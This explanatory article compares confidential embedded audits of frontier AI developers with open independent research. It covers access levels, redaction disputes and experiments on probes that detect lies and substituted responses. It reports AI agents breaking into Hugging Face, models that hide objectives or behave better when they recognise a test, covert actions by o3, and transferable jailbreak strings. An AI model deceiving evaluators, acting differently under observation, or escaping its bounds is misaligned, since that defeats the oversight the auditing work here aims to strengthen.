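# Access for AI auditors and researchers: confidential audits compared with open research

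## What access to an AI system means and who gets it

Access means what an outsider may see of an AI system and the company behind it, and what the outsider may do with it. The terms vary widely. A university researcher with an ordinary account can prompt a public chatbot, read its replies and publish the results without asking anyone. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, have worked with employee-level access since October 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, they carry Anthropic laptops and use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but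 can require them to remove certain information from a report before it is published.

The university researcher can show every prompt and reply to anyone who doubts the result, but cannot learn what the company knew when it released the chatbot. METR's staff can learn much of that, but their readers have to take part of it on trust. The terms of access affect both the depth and the credibility of an assessment. *Depth* usually means how much of the evidence relevant to a question an assessor can examine. *Credibility* is how much reason a reader who did not see the evidence has to believe the published finding.

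### Assessors, contracts and levels of access

The *developer* is the company that builds the AI system. An *evaluator* is an outside party that tests a model or assesses its risks, with or without a formal standard. An *auditor* checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, usually under contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for auditing. It calls for auditors to verify leading developers' safety and security claims "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have a stake in the idea.

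The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for the word "audit". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. If she is right, much of what is called auditing is still evaluation, which relies on the evaluator's judgement where an accounting audit would rely on a standard.

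An *independent researcher* studies a system on a question of their own choosing, without a commission from the developer. They depend on *open researcher access*, which is offered on general terms and gives the developer no control over the question or the publication. A developer can suspend their accounts or sue them, and a *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from both. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop held by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence called for a safe harbour. Software security already had legal protections and paid rewards for people who report flaws, but general-purpose AI did not. A *vetted researcher* is approved by a public authority to receive a company's non-public data.

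An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. People who work inside a developer or with its secrets normally sign a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract that forbids them to share confidential information without consent. The clauses that matter most to the public are the *approval right*, which lets the developer block a report's publication, and the *redaction right*, which lets it remove specified information from a published report.

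Separate terms describe access to the model itself. *Black-box* access is only the ability to send inputs and observe outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or the full text of its reasoning. *White-box* access covers the weights (the numerical parameters set by training) and the activations (the values the model computes while producing a reply), often with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Usage varies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies activations as grey-box, and training data and development documents as white-box, so a contract that promises "grey-box access" needs to list what that includes.

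### Model, system and organisation

An outsider can assess a model, a system or an organisation, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. Hurel and colleagues define a model as a trained neural network, including its architecture and weights. A system is an application built on that model, with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write malware. The refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a tester with an ordinary account often cannot tell which. If another company then builds a product on the same model without the filter, the test result no longer applies. Likewise, a tester who gets the model to write malware without the filter has not shown that the chatbot's users can do the same.

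The organisation is the company that trains, secures and runs the AI system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine its information security, how it makes safety decisions, and the AI systems it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that admissions of similar incidents followed. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole from one component examined in isolation. Tests of ChatGPT through a public account reveal little about how well OpenAI contains the agents it runs for its own purposes.

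Evidence about an organisation comes largely from documents and people. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The categories of black-, grey- and white-box access fit this kind of evidence badly, because an evaluator could have a copy of the weights and still not know whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring system.

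### Why developers withhold information

Developers give four main reasons for keeping information back: trade secrets, users' privacy, misuse and security.

Privacy is the simplest reason for restrictions. People type medical, legal and business matters into chatbots, and they did not agree to have an outside evaluator read them. According to NDTV, even METR's team at Anthropic gets no customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Readers could also misuse a report, since a full account of how a tester got past a model's safeguards can serve as instructions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites usefulness to malicious actors as one reason not to publish some safety information.

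The security argument is that a developer giving unreleased material to a small nonprofit relies on that nonprofit's security as well as its own. Hurel and her co-authors list seven categories of risk from third-party access, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. Their project drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at the expense of METR, an AI evaluator. In May, they probed METR's infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that staff had left open by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

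Trade secrets cause the hardest disputes, because the secret can also be the evidence. In the autumn of 2026 METR studied how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The best evidence was information about what makes the research go faster, and Anthropic redacted much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. His warning about a roadmap is a safety argument and deserves some weight, but it also coincides with the company's commercial interest, and a reader who has not seen the redacted passages cannot tell how much each consideration counted.

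When developers withhold this much, the public has to rely on what they publish about themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, said at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Self-assessment can be a problem even when it is honest. Brundage and colleagues point out that published results rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and an outsider cannot find out whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

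Small differences between the public and private versions of a report can matter, as Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

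The public sentence was therefore defensible on the company's own figures, but METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could have suspected this but could not have checked it.

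### The arrangements in use

The table lists the main ways in which outsiders get access. Its entries describe the usual case, and individual contracts depart from it.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who chooses the question | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model's weights and activations, on the researcher's own computers | The researcher | The researcher |
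| Ordinary account | Replies of the public product | The researcher | The researcher, within the terms of service |
| Researcher programme | The public product, often with free credits or extra features | The researcher, though the developer picks among applicants | Usually the researcher; programmes differ |
| Contracted testing | Often an unreleased model, for a limited period | Developer and evaluator, in the contract | Depends on the contract; the developer may hold an approval or redaction right |
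| Review of an unredacted report | The private version of the developer's risk report, sometimes with internal data and interviews | Largely the developer, whose report sets the subject | The reviewer, subject to redaction; in some contracts the developer must approve |
| Embedding | Internal models, documents, tools and staff, with exceptions | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The evaluator, subject to redaction |
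| Government testing | Models before and after release | The agency, by agreement with the developer | Agency and developer, under their agreement |
| Legally vetted research | Company data that an authority has approved for the project | The researcher, with the authority's approval | The researcher, within privacy and secrecy rules |

Brundage and his co-authors found in early 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and public products, and that developers who granted more access did so through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. Legal rights of access are still uncommon.

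Government testing grew out of voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and that November the institute and its British counterpart released a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Early in 2025 the American institute authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers in this scheme could choose whether to share their results with governments. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

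Embedding is the newest arrangement, and its terms vary widely. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire's findings go primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares its role to contract work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Transluce can work only with models, documents and researchers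 that OpenAI has approved in advance. That article is critical of the pilot, and the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.

### Depth and freedom to publish

In 2026, giving up the freedom to publish has not always gained an assessor deep access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has been reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of the company's three tiers of access and needs approval to publish. Limited time can reduce depth as much as a narrow scope does. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated inside OpenAI for six days in total, and that they had so much material to go through that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

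Deep access can also come with wide freedom to publish. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Except where it noted otherwise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contained no redactions that were important to its conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) also published a critical review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse.

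For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, along with interviews, and could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. But the report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's contract let it disclose this and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR also had extensive access in an earlier study that year, which covered Anthropic and other developers, but there it could show readers far more of the evidence.

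All these cases involve METR, which takes no payment from developers and which several developers want as a partner. An evaluator that is less prominent, or that depends on a developer's fees, may not get the same terms.

Open weights give white-box access and the greatest freedom, since anyone can download the model, examine it and publish the results. This is about as deep as access goes for questions about a model's internal workings. But the weights would have been of very little use for METR's question about Anthropic, which was whether AI had begun to speed up the company's own research.

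## Deciding how much access an assessment needs

How much access an assessment needs depends on the claim it tests. An assessor can first write the claim in a form that evidence could refute, then list the evidence that would refute it, and finally request the least access that provides that evidence.

Suppose a bank says that its loan model approves men and women at nearly the same rate. An assessor can test this without the weights by submitting applications and comparing the approval rates. A clear difference would refute the claim. Suppose instead that a developer says its model cannot help anyone write working malware. Refusals from the public chatbot prove little, since a filter may have produced them. The assessor needs a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse (a "helpful-only" model), with the filters switched off. This is still black-box access, but an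 ordinary account does not provide it. If the developer says that it followed its own release procedure, the evidence is in decision records and in what staff remember, and access to the model will not help.

Assessors have practical reasons to ask for no more access than the claim requires. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the drawbacks wider access can have for a developer. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its words may be able to work out details of its architecture, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Assessors who see less confidential information also have less to keep out of the published report.

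Refuting a claim often takes much less access than supporting it. If a developer claims that its model cannot produce working malware, a single example refutes the claim, however the tester obtained it, but a month of failed attempts supports it only weakly. Charnock and colleagues note that prompting cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends on the techniques the tester uses to draw out what the model can do. An assessor who wants to reassure the public therefore has to ask for more access than one who is looking for a fault.

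Assessors following this procedure cannot list evidence they do not know exists. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). A request for access should therefore include a way to ask for more once the work has begun. Brundage and colleagues want agreements to specify when access may expand and to provide for quick mediation of disputes. They also want auditors to follow established auditing standards by drawing an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without adequate justification.

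### Access levels and assurance levels

Two sets of levels from January 2026 can serve as shorthand for such requests. Charnock and colleagues wrote theirs for tests of dangerous capabilities, partly because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it concretely. They consider access to the model, information about it and time to work separately, then combine them into three Access Levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the one before.

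| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including versions from different points in training, a helpful-only version, the full reasoning text and filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt and tools; intended behaviour; topics included in and excluded from the training data; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and new models that pose low systemic risk |
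| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Tool configurations and sampling settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters | Contents of the training datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the result |

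Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. Gradients show how the model's output would change if its weights or inputs changed slightly.

Charnock and colleagues think today's leading developers can clearly provide AL2 access. Developers have often provided less than even AL1. In 2025, for example, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper relies on public information about the access developers grant, so it may miss better terms in private contracts. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

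The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. That confidence depends on access, as well as time, staff and independence. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor gets | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text, logits and filters that can be switched off; an organisation chart, written statements and some staff interviews | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
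| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; the ability to remove all safeguards; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
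| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the computing hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find mistakes and sloppy work but is less likely to find deliberate deception, and should word conclusions accordingly. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that in three weeks of testing through an API (an interface that lets programs query the model), they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. After an AAL-2 audit, they could add that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very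 difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

Levels with the same number do not match across the two schemes. AAL-1 includes logits, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access and grant in full only at AL3. They also class some access to activations as grey-box but do not list activations under AL2. A request for "AL2" or "grey-box access" therefore needs to list the specific access it covers. Both schemes rest on expert judgement, and neither measures how much an additional kind of access improves a finding.

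### An experiment on access, queries and compute

Goyal and Cen, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Ho, of Stanford, tried to measure this in a paper published in November 2026. They studied access together with data (the number of queries an auditor can make) and compute (represented by the size of the auditor's analysis tool). For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it had and how many parameters it contained, then scored it on cases that were not in its training data. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

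If deep access with few queries reaches the same score as shallow access with many queries, then access and queries can substitute for each other on that task. Goyal and colleagues hope exchange rates between the two will help negotiations, since an auditor who cannot get a model's internals could ask for more queries instead.

The method is for researchers who want to set standards, and an auditor could not use it on an ordinary assignment. It requires every level of access to the audited models, and its users must already know the right answers because the probes learn from labelled examples. The scores are lower bounds, since a better technique might achieve more with the same resources.

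### Fairness gaps and the number of queries

For their fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes) on synthetic data, adjusting the training so that they differed widely in how equally they treated two groups. The probe had to use 4 to 100 queries to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction and to the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the classifier's computation) reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

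Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs. The outputs already contain the information an auditor needs to measure the gap, and the main difficulty is having too few of them.

The result about compute is less general because the probes had to learn from examples how to turn a set of responses into an estimate, and some of the smallest had layers only one or two neurons wide. An auditor who subtracts one approval rate from the other needs hardly any compute.

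That auditor can calculate in advance how many queries to request. Let p₁ and p₂ be the approval rates they expect in the two groups, and d the margin of error they will accept. For 95% confidence, the number of queries per group is

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

The bracket adds the variances of a yes-or-no decision in the two groups. The factor 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. With approval rates of 50% and 40%, the bracket comes to 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. To estimate the ten-point gap to within 2 points, the auditor needs 3.8416 × 0.49 ÷ 0.0004, or about 4,706 queries per group. Estimating it to within 5 points takes only about 753, because the number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The formula assumes that the auditor draws random samples of equal size from each group.

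The bank's claim determines which margin of error is good enough. If the bank says there is no gap, an estimate of ten points, give or take five, is enough to refute it. If it says the gap is below seven points, the auditor needs the narrower margin.

By the same formula, a simple subtraction based on 100 queries, 50 per group, would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues therefore concerns auditors with very few queries, and even they gained little from access to the internals.

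For a claim of this kind, an auditor gains more by negotiating a higher query limit than by negotiating access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on commercial products may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. They add that log-probabilities can reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. If a language model sometimes approves and sometimes rejects the same application, the auditor can look at its probability of answering "approve" instead of repeating the query many times. The auditor would still need a large sample of applicants, because applicants differ.

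### Substituted responses

The sampling formula is only useful if the developer answers honestly. A developer that wanted a biased model to look fair could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers to test whether an auditor could detect this. For each query, they chose a similar input for which the classifier made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe took the query and the reported response as input and predicted whether they belonged together.

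The researchers scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1.

With predictions alone, the probes stayed near 0.50, whether they had one query per model or 1,400. A yes or no contains no trace of the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the average across all amounts of data and compute by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, but it includes probes with a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. More queries helped up to about 100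 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

How well the cheating can be detected depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers used the nearest input with the opposite prediction as the substitute, without matching the confidence. These substitutes tended to have raw scores close to zero, and access to the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection.

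The experiment also assumes that a developer who substitutes a different input passes on the real activations for that input. The developer could try to fake those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than one output. Cryptographic proof of which model answered would address the problem more directly. An auditor who has neither such proof nor access to the model's internals can still compare its answers with those from another source, such as a customer's account. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 to confirm that the model they examine is the one the company deploys.

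### Lie detection

The third task used four real open-weight language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. At higher levels of access, it also received a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and then hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

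| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. The probes that scored 0.90 also used log-probabilities, which many evaluators do not get. Access to the first hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

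Goyal and colleagues conclude that more access, data or compute can make up for less of the others. Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because testers will struggle to find some faults without a model's internals, whatever else they receive. They were thinking more about information and time than about queries, but the results of these two tasks fit their view better. No number of queries replaced internals in the substitution task, and in the lie task, thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for lacking access to one hidden layer.

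Mistral was an exception. On that model, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88, while 100 transcripts with one layer scored 0.85, and deeper layers continued to help. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore be wrong for another. However, the deeper layers probably helped partly because the experiment compressed each layer to 256 numbers. A simple statistical model given the uncompressed layer nearest the output scored 0.994 on Mistral, and adding the other layers raised this only to 0.997.

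All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers also tried the probes on three other kinds. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model deliberately picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question of the same sort. In the third, it misdescribes its own character. With all the data and layers, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice questions, it fell to about chance, at 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

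More transcripts and deeper access did not reliably help probes detect unfamiliar lies. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score of probes with access to hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028. On the wrong-option lies, scores were highest with log-probabilities and fell modestly when the researchers added hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had adapted too closely to the lies in their training data. This matters because an auditor who suspects deception seldom knows what form it will take.

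The high scores also call for caution. The researchers note that an instruction to lie may leave traces in the model's activations, so the probe could be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. On Llama, the drop was smallest for lies about the model's own character, where the hidden instruction can also include a command to lie.

The design probably also underestimates what an auditor can do with text alone, because the probe read each reply as a compressed count of its words and had no information about the world. In one transcript, Llama claims that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine, which an auditor could refute with an atlas. Liars' Bench established what each model believed by asking it under neutral conditions, which is a black-box method. An auditor allowed to repeat a question in a different setting could catch many of these lies without access to activations.

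The two tasks with small classifiers can show which kind of evidence helps with which question, but not how large the gains would be on a commercial language model, because the classifiers took five inputs and had three hidden layers.

### The case against black-box audits

The case against relying on queries alone originated in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it as evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger could send a million prompts without finding it. Fine-tuning can also bring out harmful behaviour that a model does not normally show, which helps evaluators judge the worst it could do. The response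 to developers' worry about theft is that evaluators can run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work on the developer's premises.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a widely cited auditing game from 2025 in which teams examined a model whose trainers had given it a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to the API did not. The game was closer to a real investigation than any of Goyal and colleagues' own tasks, because nobody told the teams what to look for. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which made the difference. If it was the training data, the lesson would be about access to documents and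 datasets as much as about white-box methods. With so few teams, it is also possible that one was simply better or luckier.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for deeper access to current models. Apollo wrote it with AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, and both would benefit from such access. Their central concern is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. If a model behaves well only during tests, the results are poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

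Apollo's most direct evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI. When researchers removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it involves editing the model's reasoning before the model continues.

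A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of its model Mythos Preview and, according to Apollo Research, found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

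Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to receive, at minimum, the model's full reasoning text, the ability to fine-tune it, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the model's activations. If a developer can steer its model so that it no longer detects that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Outside evaluators should also get every other kind of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

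Goyal and colleagues' findings partly support this. Queries alone could not expose substituted responses, and access to one hidden layer helped a great deal with familiar lies. But "white-box access" is a much broader request than those results justify. An auditor who wanted only the layer nearest the output could leave the weights, the gradients and the other layers with the developer. The title of Casper's paper does not hold for some claims, since an honest interface and enough queries are sufficient to measure an approval gap. Goyal and colleagues also cite recent work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which deception probes with white-box access did only slightly better than black-box ones.

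The lie probes' poor results on unfamiliar lies raise doubts about one part of Apollo's evidence. Anthropic built some of its detectors for unspoken evaluation awareness from contrasting sets of prompts. If these detectors have the same weakness as the lie probes, they could miss forms of awareness that those prompts did not represent, so a low reading would be weak evidence that the model was unaware of being evaluated.

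Diminishing returns are a weaker objection to the rest of Apollo's argument. The probes in the experiment only read activations, whereas researchers in the o3 study changed what the model was reasoning about and observed what it did next. Even if adding a sixth hidden layer barely improves a lie detector, we can't infer from that how much an evaluator would gain from being able to steer a model. Nobody has run the corresponding experiment for steering or fine-tuning, and Goyal and colleagues list access to weights and training data as future work.

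In the meantime, evaluators can still limit their request to the access they need to test the developer's claim. If a developer says that its model behaves as safely in use as in tests, a change in behaviour once the model stops suspecting a test would be evidence against that claim. To look for such a change, an evaluator needs to edit the model's reasoning or steer the model through an interface the developer provides. Neither requires a copy of the weights. Apollo's rule of equal access is a good basis for asking, because a developer can hardly call a method irrelevant after using it in its own safety tests. However, the rule doesn't help if the developer never looked for this change in behaviour.

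## Testing a system from outside, without a contract

Independent researchers decide what to study and what to report, but unless they work with open weights, they depend on a service the developer runs. The developer can change that service during a study, suspend their accounts or sue them.

### Reading the rules and choosing a route

A researcher needs to read the company's usage policy and terms of service before the first test. The usage policy lists what customers may not do with the system, including many things that are legal. Under the terms of service, breaking that policy is a breach of contract, so the company can close the account or sue.

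*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service for popular AI systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed the systems' flaws. A researcher has to get past a chatbot's safeguards to show that they fail, and the terms forbade this whatever the purpose.

Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check these cases. In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, reported with Gary Marcus that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit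 cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

The threat of suspension also affects what people study. A researcher who needs the account for other work may choose a harmless prompt attack over a dangerous one, or test text rather than images because offensive images would attract more attention. Longpre et al. base this on informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do safety research. They acknowledge that this leaves out people whom the risk had deterred from doing such research, so the number of studies that never happened is unknown.

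Researchers should choose between an ordinary account, a researcher programme and open weights according to the claim they want to test. Longpre and his co-authors had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into a programme. Some applicants to such programmes never received an answer. Researchers who use open weights have no account to lose, and their copy of the model doesn't change.

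A result from an open model does not automatically apply to a commercial product. Open models also come with licences, and the one for Meta's Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

Researchers can develop an attack on an open model, where failed attempts have no consequences, and then try it on a commercial one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open models to compute strings of apparently random text that made a model answer harmful requests, and found that the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots.

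### Running the tests

A commercial model can change during a study. Academic researchers told the U.S. Copyright Office that companies retire models under test, alter them without documentation and withdraw previously available outputs (*Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). Some companies do not disclose which model a product uses.

Researchers cannot prevent this, but they can make it visible. The log should give the full version name (if the company offers one), the time of each query, the settings, any system prompt, and the exact text of every input and output. It also helps to repeat a few control prompts throughout the study. Suppose a model refuses a control prompt in 90 of 100 attempts in the first week and in 70 of 100 in the fourth. The standard error of the difference is

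√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.055

The drop of 0.20 is more than three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 attempts each week, the same drop would be about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would remain a plausible explanation. The control prompts can show that something changed, but not whether it was the model, its instructions or a filter.

Rate limits, which cap the number of queries in a given period, make this problem worse by prolonging the study. In the earlier example, measuring the bank's approval gap to within two points took about 9,400 queries. At 100 a day, that would take 94 days.

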